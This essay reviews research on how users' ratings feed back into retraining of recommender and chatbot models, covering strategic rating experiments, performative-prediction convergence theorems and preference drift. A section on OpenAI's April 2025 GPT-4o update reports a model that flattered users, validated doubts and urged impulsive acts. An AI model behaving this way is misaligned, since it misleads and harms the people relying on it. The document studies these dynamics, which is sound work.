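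People who had heard that likes mattered gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than the third group, and people who had heard that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer. On average, the first group rated 11.7 songs and the second 6.4. Average listening time did not differ detectably between the three groups. People who knew that listening time counted seemed to spread it more unevenly, staying longer with some songs and leaving others sooner, as one would to send a signal, but this result just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

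The promise of personal recommendations had a broader effect. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on controls such as pause and back. They also spent almost a fifth less time on each song, apparently so that they could react to more songs. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who often used music services but only 1.5 among those who rarely did, which fits the idea that people make more effort when they have more to gain. The researchers compared several subgroups, though, so this difference needs confirming.

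Participants in such a study may do what they think the researchers want, a problem called experimenter demand. Someone told that the algorithm takes likes into account may press the button because that seems to be the task. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the listening-time group gave fewer likes although their instructions never mentioned likes. This isn't conclusive, because an obliging participant could infer from "more attention to listening time" that everything else would get less. The researchers also note that each person heard only one description of the study's purpose and so could hardly guess what was being compared. The extra clicks on pause and back are better evidence, because nothing in the instructions suggested that the researchers were counting them. Still, people who expected recommendations may have clicked more because they found the session more interesting.

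If participants were acting strategically, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to being told what the algorithm tracked. The researchers found no such difference, but with only about 110 people in each of the six groups, they could easily have missed a moderate one. People who thought the algorithm was learning about the general public also seem to have adapted to it. Their situation is more relevant to a large chatbot, where ratings train a model that everyone shares, but people would also adapt this way if they only wanted to help the researchers.

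The number of likes and dislikes does not show whether any of them were false. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to twelve songs she enjoys, when she would otherwise have done so for only six of them, is being honest each time. Some participants did misreport. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear similar bands. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

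These remarks come from a survey at the end of the study, in which 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. The researchers also asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in everyday life, and had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times. On average, it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a single run could easily have put it near 30% or 65%. The question also gave examples, such as a thumbs-up meant only to bring up similar songs, which may have encouraged people to agree. Some strategies people described, such as browsing in private mode or keeping several accounts, had nothing to do with ratings. The survey suggests that trying to steer algorithms is common,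 but 47% is a very rough estimate.

### From songs and bargains to thumbs

Chatbot users have less to lose by misreporting than players of the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects an offer loses money, whereas a user who presses thumbs-down on a good answer still has the answer. If people will give up a few cents to train an AI, this smaller loss is unlikely to stop them from giving a false rating. But the participants had to accept or reject an offer in every round, and chatbot users almost never rate. The ultimatum experiments therefore can't show whether knowing about training makes more people rate, or which people. The music study suggests that the effect could be large, since a single instruction greatly changed the number of ratings.

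The experiments also provide little evidence about how people's influence over a system affects their behavior. The 2023 participants heard that an AI would learn from their choices, but not exactly how, so they could reasonably have supposed that their choices counted for a lot. Among a million raters of a chatbot, someone who considers her influence would see little point in misreporting, while someone who follows a norm might do it anyway. An experiment that told some people they were one of ten trainers and others that they were one of a million would help distinguish these two types of rater.

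In the music study, people rated more when they expected the algorithm to serve them personally. Most thumbs ratings on large chatbots come with no such promise, which suggests that knowing their ratings train the model affects chatbot users less. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the general-taste group expected no recommendations at all, whereas someone who rates a shared chatbot will probably use its next version.

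People also agree more about fair splits than about good answers. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone who changed their behaviour moved in the same direction, so the change shows up clearly in the average. Users who want a warmer chatbot and users who want a cooler one would change their ratings in opposite directions, so their changes could cancel out in the average even if many users were rating strategically.

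Cen and colleagues describe a related problem for companies that test a new algorithm by counting likes. Users may press like more often because they prefer the new recommendations, or because they dislike them and are trying to get different ones. The same problem could arise in an A/B test of a chatbot if many of its users rated strategically. A company that looked only at the total number of positive ratings could then deploy the worse version.

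### An experiment with chatbot users

None of these experiments asked people to rate a chatbot's answers. A chatbot company could run such an experiment by varying the text beside its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It would recruit only new users, because existing users may already have rating habits, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read that ratings help train the next version for everyone, another that ratings adjust only the user's own assistant, and the third that the company records ratings but does not train on them. The three messages would be equally prominent so that the groups feel equally observed.

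The company would have to do what each line promised. A laboratory could also do this on a small scale. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) let participants' choices in a money-sharing game train an algorithm that affected later participants.

To detect strategic ratings, the company could ask users in advance how warm they would like the chatbot to be, then make some answers slightly warmer than usual and others slightly cooler. Strategic users would rate each answer according to whether approving it would make the next model warmer or cooler. Telling users that their ratings train everyone's chatbot should therefore raise approval of the warmer answers among users who want more warmth and lower it among those who want less. Researchers who compared only total thumbs-ups could miss both effects because they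 could cancel out.

The main practical difficulty is that ratings are scarce. Suppose 30% of ratings are thumbs-down and the message raises this to 33%. The company would need about 3,800 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If users rated answers as rarely as Meta's users leave hearts, that would take 3.8 million messages per group, and more if the same people rated repeatedly. A large chatbot company has that much traffic, but a university laboratory would have to pay people to rate every answer, so it would learn nothing about who rates answers voluntarily.

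The company could also train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and compare how the models score the same answers. Users who know about the loop may change their ratings in ways that hardly affect these scores, in which case their strategy would have little effect on the next model even if many of them used it.

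## When repeated retraining converges

Strategic users react to the current model, their ratings train the next one, and then they react to that one. Repeated retraining may settle after a few rounds, or each new model may miss what users want by more than the last. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions that guarantee it settles. The result covers any system whose predictions affect the data it later learns from.

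### Users who overcorrect

Suppose again that a company sets its model's warmth to the mean of users' reports on a scale from 0 to 10. This time users don't calculate their best reports. Each user starts from her ideal and exaggerates in proportion to her dissatisfaction with the current model. If she wants 5 and the current warmth is 8, the model is 3 points too warm for her, and if she exaggerates by half of that, she reports 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Call the proportion k, the current warmth θ(t) and the users' mean ideal m. The next model's warmth is then

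θ(t+1) = m + k(m − θ(t)) = (1 + k)m − kθ(t).

Suppose everyone wants a warmth of 5 and the first model has a warmth of 8. If k = 0.5, the next models have warmths of 3.5, 5.75, 4.625 and 5.19, and the sequence converges to 5. If k = 1, the warmth alternates between 2 and 8 forever. If k = 1.2, the warmth goes to 1.4 and then to 9.32, and the next mean report would be below 0. Reports can only range from 0 to 10, so from then on the warmth alternates between 0 and 10. If the users had reported sincerely, they would have got a warmth of 5 in the first round.

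Subtracting m from both sides gives a simpler formula for the error:

θ(t+1) − m = −k(θ(t) − m).

Each round multiplies the error by −k. The minus sign makes the model overshoot, and the error shrinks only if k is less than 1. With k = 0.5, an error of 3 points falls below 0.1 in five rounds. With k = 0.9, it takes 33 rounds. That is a week on Cursor's five-hour cycle and about eight years for a company that releases a model every three months.

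Most raters may not exaggerate. If only a share s of them do, and their tastes are the same on average as everyone else's, each round multiplies the error by −sk instead. If a tenth of raters exaggerate with k = 3, the error shrinks by 70% per round, so a loop with mostly sincere raters is hard to destabilise. But it may settle away from the mean ideal if the exaggerators' tastes differ from everyone else's. If 90% of raters want a warmth of 4 and report it sincerely, while 10% want 6 and exaggerate with k = 2, the mean ideal is 4.2 but the warmth settles at 4.5, as if the exaggerators were a quarter of the raters.

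Disagreement also affects whether retraining converges, because users can't report ratings beyond the ends of the scale. In the earlier voting example, five users wanted 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9. If they exaggerate with k = 1.2 and the first model has a warmth of 8, three of them report 0 and two report 10. The warmth moves in one round to 4.0, the Nash equilibrium of the voting game, and stays there. When users disagree strongly, their opposing reports offset each other and prevent the back-and-forth swings that can occur when users agree.

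### The convergence theorem

In the general framework, θ stands for all of a model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D gives the data D(θ) that users produce while the company deploys model θ. The loss of model θ on a data point z is ℓ(z; θ). In each round of repeated retraining, the company finds the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t)) and deploys it as θ(t+1). A model θ is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) returns θ.

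The theorem uses three numbers. Sensitivity, written ε, limits how much the data can change when the model does:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two models' parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of data. If each set were a pile of earth, W would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. In the warmth example, raising the warmth by one point lowers everyone's report by k points, so ε = k.

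The other two numbers describe the slope of the loss, which training follows downhill. The slope changes by at least γ when the model's parameters change by one unit, and by at most β when a data point changes by one unit. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A company can find the mean report by minimising the squared loss ½(θ − z)², whose slope is θ − z. This slope changes by exactly one when either θ or z changes by one, so γ = β = 1.

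Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, θₛ, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey that is also called *Performative Prediction*, write the result as

‖θ(t) − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ(0) − θₛ‖.

In the warmth example εβ/γ equals k, and the error shrinks by exactly that factor in every round.

The proof compares two models that the company might deploy, a distance d apart. Their data can differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given point can differ by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the minimum and rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from it, so a change of βεd in the slope can move the minimum by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves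 exactly one model unchanged. Each round of retraining multiplies any other model's distance from that one by at most εβ/γ.

### When a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. The case k = 1 shows this for sensitivity. Their example for curvature uses the loss y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and users who respond to model θ by producing the data y = εθ. If θ starts slightly positive, y is positive too, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between the two ends even if ε is one in a million, because a straight-line loss is lowest at one end of the range however slight its slope.

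A stable model may exist even though retraining never reaches it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Herbert Simon's 1954 argument about election forecasts. On a graph of the next warmth against the current one, with both scales running from 0 to 10, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal somewhere, and there the next warmth equals the current one. When everyone wants 5 and k = 1.2, the line crosses at 5, but retraining moves the warmth away from 5.

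If users' reactions jump, there may be no level of warmth that retraining leaves unchanged. Suppose everyone reports 10 when the warmth is below 5 and 0 otherwise, a crude version of users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down to move the model in the direction they want. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 10. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that jumps are common wherever someone acts on a cutoff. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the pupils' actual chances jump at that threshold.

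Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the company deploy several models at random. In the example, it could give half its users a warmth of 4.99 and the other half 5.01. Half the reports would then be 10 and the rest 0, and no single level of warmth would fit the combined reports noticeably better than this mixture. They prove that such a mixture exists however users react, as long as the company trains with a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly at each step in the direction that reduces its loss, has this property when the loss is convex. Finding a single stable model is much harder. When εβ/γ is well above 1, it is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

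Plain retraining doesn't produce such a mixture by itself. When k = 1, users report 8 under a warmth of 2 and 2 under a warmth of 8, so a mixture of those two models fits the reports far worse than a warmth of 5 would. Earlier methods had to deploy very many models to find a stable mixture, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to use fewer.

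### Stable but not optimal

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it induces, but another model might have a lower loss on its own data. The performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast under squared loss is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Raising the forecast from 62.5% to 66.7% makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

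Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the data people currently produce, and steering changes that data so that it is easier to fit. Repeated retraining involves only learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it induces gives no sign that another model would be better. In the example with 10% exaggerators, a company whose model has settled at 4.5 finds a mean report of exactly 4.5 and has no reason to suspect that the mean ideal is 4.2.

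If users' reactions shift all reports by the same amount, as in the warmth example without the ends of the scale, the stable and optimal models coincide. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) proves this for a class of problems that includes the example when k is below 1. It also proves that the two differ whenever the model affects how spread out the data is. Suppose the mean ideal is 5, k = 0.5, and users disagree more about warm models than about cool ones, with the standard deviation of their reports equal to 1 + 0.3θ. Retraining still settles at 5, but the optimal warmth is about 4.7. The loss is 4% higher at 5 than at the optimum because reports about a cooler model are more alike and so easier to fit.

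An optimal model in this sense isn't necessarily better for users. They want 5 on average, and the company would be giving them 4.7 only to make their reports more predictable. A company using this definition would have to choose a loss that measures what it cares about, and the fit to users' ratings may not do that.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the two kinds of model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point changes. The models must therefore be close when users hardly react. On the warmth scale L is 10, so a sensitivity of 0.01 keeps them within 0.2 points of each other. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the limit is 10 points, the length of the whole scale, so it gives no information.

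### How far each update moves the model

The company need not move all the way to the mean report. If it moves a fraction η of the way, the rule becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(mean report − θ(t)),

and each round multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 + k). The sequence converges if η(1 + k) < 2. With k = 1.2, full retraining swings from one end of the scale to the other, but moving halfway takes the warmth from 8 to 4.7 and then to 5.03. However strongly users exaggerate, a small enough η will settle the loop.

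Companies already limit their updates in a similar way when they use a KL penalty, though its effect depends on which model they measure distance from. In the warmth example, a penalty of (λ/2)(θ − θ(t))² on distance from the current model is the same as choosing η = 1/(1 + λ). It slows the model's movement without changing where it settles. A penalty on distance from a fixed starting model also prevents large swings, but it keeps pulling the model back toward that starting point. With k = 1.2, λ = 0.5 and a starting model at 8, the warmth settles at about 5.6 instead of 5.

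Keeping old ratings works like shrinking η over time. If the company sets the warmth to the mean of all reports so far, the second round moves it halfway to the latest mean report, the third round a third of the way, and so on. With k = 1.2, the warmth goes from 8 to 1.4, then 5.36, then 5.10. After a hundred rounds, though, a real change in users' tastes would take a long time to affect the warmth.

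Small steps help only if users react against the model's changes. Suppose people get used to whatever they have, and their reports rise by 1.2 points when the model becomes one point warmer. With step size η, each round then multiplies the error by 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 for any positive η. A smaller step only makes the model drift away more slowly. Since the sensitivity ε doesn't capture the direction of users' reactions, a general theorem must cover this case. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent therefore still requires a small ε, whatever the step size.

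### Feedback that reinforces the model

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the model strongly influences the ratings. His example is a video site that trains a model to predict how long people will watch each video. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. He assumes that the average outcome for each video is αq + cf, where q is a stable signal such as the video's quality, f is the current prediction, and α and c measure the influence of each. If the company retrains with the squared loss and adds a penalty δf² on large predictions, the next prediction is

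(αq + cf) / (1 + δ).

Repeated retraining converges if and only if c lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle, however strong the feedback is. Their limit is αq/(1 + δ − c), which is proportional to quality, so the videos end up in the right order even though the predicted values are wrong. For example, if c = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the model has nine times as much influence as quality, but repeated retraining still ends up ranking the videos by quality.

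This suits a reward model that companies use mainly to rank answers. However, c may differ between kinds of answer, and Hardt notes that each prediction then settles at its own multiple of the signal. Suppose α = 1 and δ = 0.5. A plain answer with a quality of 1 and no feedback settles at a score of 0.67, while a flattering answer with a quality of 0.8 and c = 0.5 settles at 0.80, so the lower-quality answer ranks higher.

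The warmth example follows the same formula, with c = −k and a stable signal of (1 + k)m. A penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the loop settle even when k = 1.2, but at a warmth of 4.1 instead of 5. Shrinking every score by the same factor preserves a ranking, but it changes a single setting such as warmth. Hardt's second method keeps only the relative sizes of the predictions and works for any positive c, but it doesn't cover users who push back.

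He also shows that a company can sometimes calculate the stable model without waiting for retraining to reach it. With k = 1.2, the first three warmths are 8, 1.4 and 9.32. The first change is −6.6 and the second is 7.92, which is −1.2 times the first, so the company can infer that k is 1.2. The formula then gives m = (1.4 + 1.2 × 8)/2.2 = 5. Three models are enough here even though the sequence diverges. This works only if k and m stay constant and there are enough ratings to make sampling error negligible.

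### How often the company deploys

Releasing new models more often makes the loop unstable only if it also changes how far the company moves in response to each batch of ratings, or how users react. The warmth formula doesn't include calendar time, so with k = 1.2 a company that retrains fully every day has the same swings as one that does so yearly, only sooner. A company that makes a small adjustment every day can avoid these swings.

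*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) defines greedy deploy as a schedule in which the company collects a single data point between deployments. Under lazy deploy, the company collects many data points and takes many training steps before each release. Both schedules converge when ε < γ/β, and lazy deploy can converge with fewer releases but needs more data. In the experiments of *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), greedy deploy generally did better when users reacted weakly, and lazy deploy did better when they reacted more strongly. Choosing lazy deploy on that basis would be a mistake in the warmth example with k = 1.2, because lazy deploy comes close to full retraining, which diverges.

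Frequent releases also leave less time to collect ratings. Kabra and Patel prove that if every round uses the same number of ratings, retraining never settles completely, because users also react to each round's sampling error. If the company collects 100 reports per round with a standard deviation of 3, the mean report has a standard error of 0.3. With k = 0.9, the warmth then keeps fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than twice the sampling error. Moving only a tenth of the way each round reduces the fluctuation to about 0.05. Kabra and Patel likewise recommend increasing either the amount of data or the penalty on distance from the previous model over time.

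### Users who think ahead

The users discussed so far react to the current model, but some may try to anticipate the next one. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) analyses this using level-k thinking, an idea from behavioural economics. Here k counts steps of reasoning and is unrelated to exaggeration. A level-1 user responds to the current model. A level-2 user assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out what model their data would produce, and responds to that one. A level-3 user assumes that everyone else is at level 2, and so on.

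In the warmth example with k = 0.5 and a current warmth of 8, level-2 users expect the others to bring the next warmth down to 3.5. They find this too cold, so they report 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.75. If everyone thinks this way, the warmth goes from 8 to 5.75 and then to 5.19, so one round at level 2 gives the same warmth as two rounds at level 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a share aₙ of users think at level n, each round of retraining multiplies the error by at most the sum of aₙ(εβ/γ)ⁿ over all levels. With k = 0.5 and equal numbers of users at levels 1 and 2, the factor is at most (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. In the warmth example, the actual factor is 0.125, because level-1 users report too low when level-2 users report too high. The condition ε < γ/β is unchanged. If k = 1.2, thinking ahead makes the error grow faster, since a round at level 2 multiplies it by 1.44.

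The stable model also remains the same when users look ahead. Once it is reached, the next model is the same as the current one, so users who act independently gain nothing in the long run from outguessing one another, though Zhu and colleagues find that coordinating can help. The theorem concerns users who adapt to a model they expect to face, such as job applicants who choose keywords for an automated screening system. It also applies to raters who follow a fixed rule, as in the warmth example, but not necessarily to raters who consider their own influence on the model.

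The speed of updates can also determine which side has to anticipate the other. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* describes a company that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. Beating the current filter does the spammers little good, because it will soon change. Their best email is the one that gets the most clicks after the filter has adapted to it, so they are in effect moving first. If the filter stays in place for months, they can write emails that get past it, and the company moves first. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, each arrangement leads to the equilibrium of the game in which the slower side moves first. In one standard case, where applicants can change their features but not the outcome the company is predicting, both sides do better if the applicants move first.

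This shared benefit doesn't extend to the five users who disagree about warmth, because the theorem treats the population as a single player with one goal and their goals conflict. If the company resets the warmth to the mean report before any user reconsiders her report, they are playing the earlier voting game, and exaggeration again pulls the result away from their mean ideal. Slower updates might make the users' ratings more sincere, but only if the users are impatient.

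### From a warmth setting to a language model

The theorem's conditions are strict for the logistic loss that companies use with thumbs ratings. If a reward model scores an answer r and predicts approval with probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to r is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The slope of the loss changes by one when the label flips, so β = 1. If the score were the model's only parameter, the theorem would require a sensitivity below 0.25 at best, and below 0.01 where the model is confident. These limits are worst cases. Hardt shows that if users' reactions add a fixed multiple of the score to the log-odds of approval, logistic retraining follows the same kind of formula as the warmth example and converges when the multiple is between −1 and 1.

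Real reward models are neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in their weights at all. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. Users never see the weights, so it is more natural to assume that they react to what the model does. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of the squared loss. In their theorem, retraining converges to a single set of predictions if

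√(Cε) × M/γ < 1,

where M is the steepest slope of the loss, γ is its curvature with respect to the predictions, and C limits how much the model can change the mix of cases in the data. They later extended the theorem to fix inaccuracies in the published version.

Mofakhami and colleagues' convergence theorem requires a stricter definition of sensitivity. They replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to data that never occurs under the other. For chatbots, this means that every kind of conversation users have with one version would have to occur with the next version too. They also show that with the earth mover's distance, retraining can alternate between two models forever. In their experiments, neural networks reached stable predictions on real data, but the researchers simulated people's reactions. The theorem also assumes that each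 round of training finds the best possible network, which nobody can guarantee for a large one.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. The lasting habits of the ultimatum-game participants suggest that people may not be so consistent. Hardt proves that even when reactions change over time, the effect of the starting model fades as long as the strength of the feedback always stays below a fixed limit. The models may still never settle, because they have to follow users' changing behaviour.

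The experiments with ultimatum games and music players also don't estimate ε, because they don't show how much more people change their behaviour when a model is further from what they want. A company could estimate this by giving random groups of users versions that differ in warmth and asking each group how warm the next version should be. Sincere users would give the same average answer in every group. Exaggerating users would ask for a cooler model if they had the warmer version, and the size of the difference would give k.

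After training the reward model, the company uses it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy (here, the chatbot's way of choosing its answers) can change both the rewards and what happens after each action. Users might rate answers differently and continue the conversation differently. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that random mixtures help less in this setting than Farina and Perdomo found they do for prediction.

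Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if no small change would improve it in the environments it creates, and globally stable if no other policy would do better there. His algorithm reaches local stability however users react. Global stability can be impossible even for mixtures. In one of his examples, a locally stable mixture exists but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. If there is a limit on how much a policy can change what happens next, his algorithm gets close to global stability but leaves a gap. No algorithm that learns from sampled interactions can eliminate this gap. The gap grows with the weight the company gives to later rewards and disappears if only the immediate reward counts. A company that scores each answer separately therefore avoids this problem, but one that trains a chatbot on whole conversations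 may not.

As in prediction, a stable policy can be worse than the optimal one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work had aimed only for stable policies. They give the first method that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time, provided that a penalty for predictable behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's reactions. The method deploys slightly different policies, compares their rewards and moves in the direction that did better, so it accounts for users' reactions instead of treating them as fixed. For a chatbot, this would mean a long series of A/B tests in which some users get worse versions. The proof also assumes a limited set of situations that each come up often enough to learn from, whereas most chatbot conversations never occur twice.

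## Drift when every rating is sincere

A model retrained on user ratings can drift far even when every rating is sincere. Users may prefer flattering answers, come to like whatever the model usually gives them, or leave if it serves them badly. Each of these changes the next model, and a company could easily mistake the resulting drift for manipulation by users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

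On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night its engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

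OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

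A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes how they rate. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.76. If they make up 45%, the flattering answer does, 0.79 to 0.73.

OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all of this an early assessment. It did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI did not suggest in either of its two posts that users had rated strategically.

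OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A user may enjoy a flattering answer today and think less of it next week, and both opinions are sincere.

The A/B tests before the launch were favourable, but OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in a reward built from those ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and it launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. It withdrew the update within days, so the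 incident doesn't show what many rounds of such training would do.

### Retraining on the answers people pick

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it is training on users' picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on picks from its own output. In each round the model produces K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability

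e^r(x) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where r is a fixed reward that represents users' taste. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The developer then trains the next model to reproduce what users picked, without a reward model and without using the rejected candidates.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are warm and half are plain, and 60% of users pick the warm answer when they see one of each. If the share of warm answers is p, the next model's share is

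p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6,

because a user sees two warm answers with probability p² and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of warm answers rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 60% after two, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. The other 40% of users still prefer plain answers and pick them whenever they can, but the model has almost stopped writing them.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that something similar happens for any fixed reward. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

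((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*,

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. In the example, e^r can be set to 1.5 for a warm answer and 1 for a plain one. The formula then guarantees a rise of 0.021 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.025. The average improves faster when outputs differ more in reward, but the improvement also removes those differences. In the limit the average reaches its maximum and the variance is zero. If the first model had some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the final model produces only those, in their original proportions. Variety therefore survives among answers that users like equally well, and nowhere else.

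When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and rescales the total to 100%. After t rounds, the factor is e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that a single run of RLHF with a KL penalty weight of 1/t gives the same result. A company that makes a modest adjustment in every round in effect loosens the penalty that ties the model to its starting point.

This would be welcome if users' picks depended only on whether an answer was correct, but a reward can also favour things that nobody intended. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using a classifier in place of users. When they rewarded pictures that the classifier thought were airplanes, the generator ended up producing little else. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class,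 the mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, if users find some kinds of good answer easier to recognise than others, their picks could make the rest rarer.

A developer can limit this by adding reference data (examples that don't come from users' picks) to every round of training. In the warmth example, if half of each training set is reference data with equal numbers of warm and plain answers, the share of warm answers settles at 55%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up above its level in the reference data. The model also stays within a fixed KL distance of that data if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates users choose from each time.

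The proofs assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly and trains on no other model's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies models that train on one another's outputs. In that setting, users' picks can move a model away from what users want.

### Tastes that follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues keep users' taste fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it change with exposure to the model. They describe each output x by a list of features φ(x), such as its tone, and describe users' taste in round t by a list of weights wₜ. The reward for an output is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The model and the taste then change together:

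pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β φ̄(pₜ₊₁)

In the first equation, pₜ(x) is the probability that the model produces x, and p_ref(x) is the share of x in the reference data. η is the share of the training data that users picked, and Hₜ(x) is the factor by which their picks raise or lower the share of x. In the second equation, φ̄(pₜ₊₁) is the average of the new model's features, and β is how fast users' taste moves toward that average.

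In the warmth example, suppose users start with a weight of 0.6 on warmth and 0.4 on plainness, and about 60% of them pick the warm answer. If all the weight were on warmth, 88% would pick it. In each round, suppose the weight on warmth moves halfway to the new model's share of warm answers. After ten rounds of training on picks alone, 99% of answers are warm, compared with 89% when taste is fixed, and 86% of users would now pick the warm answer. If users had started with the weights reversed, 99% of answers would be plain. A small initial preference therefore determines which style takes over, and in both cases most users surveyed at the end would say they like the answers they get.

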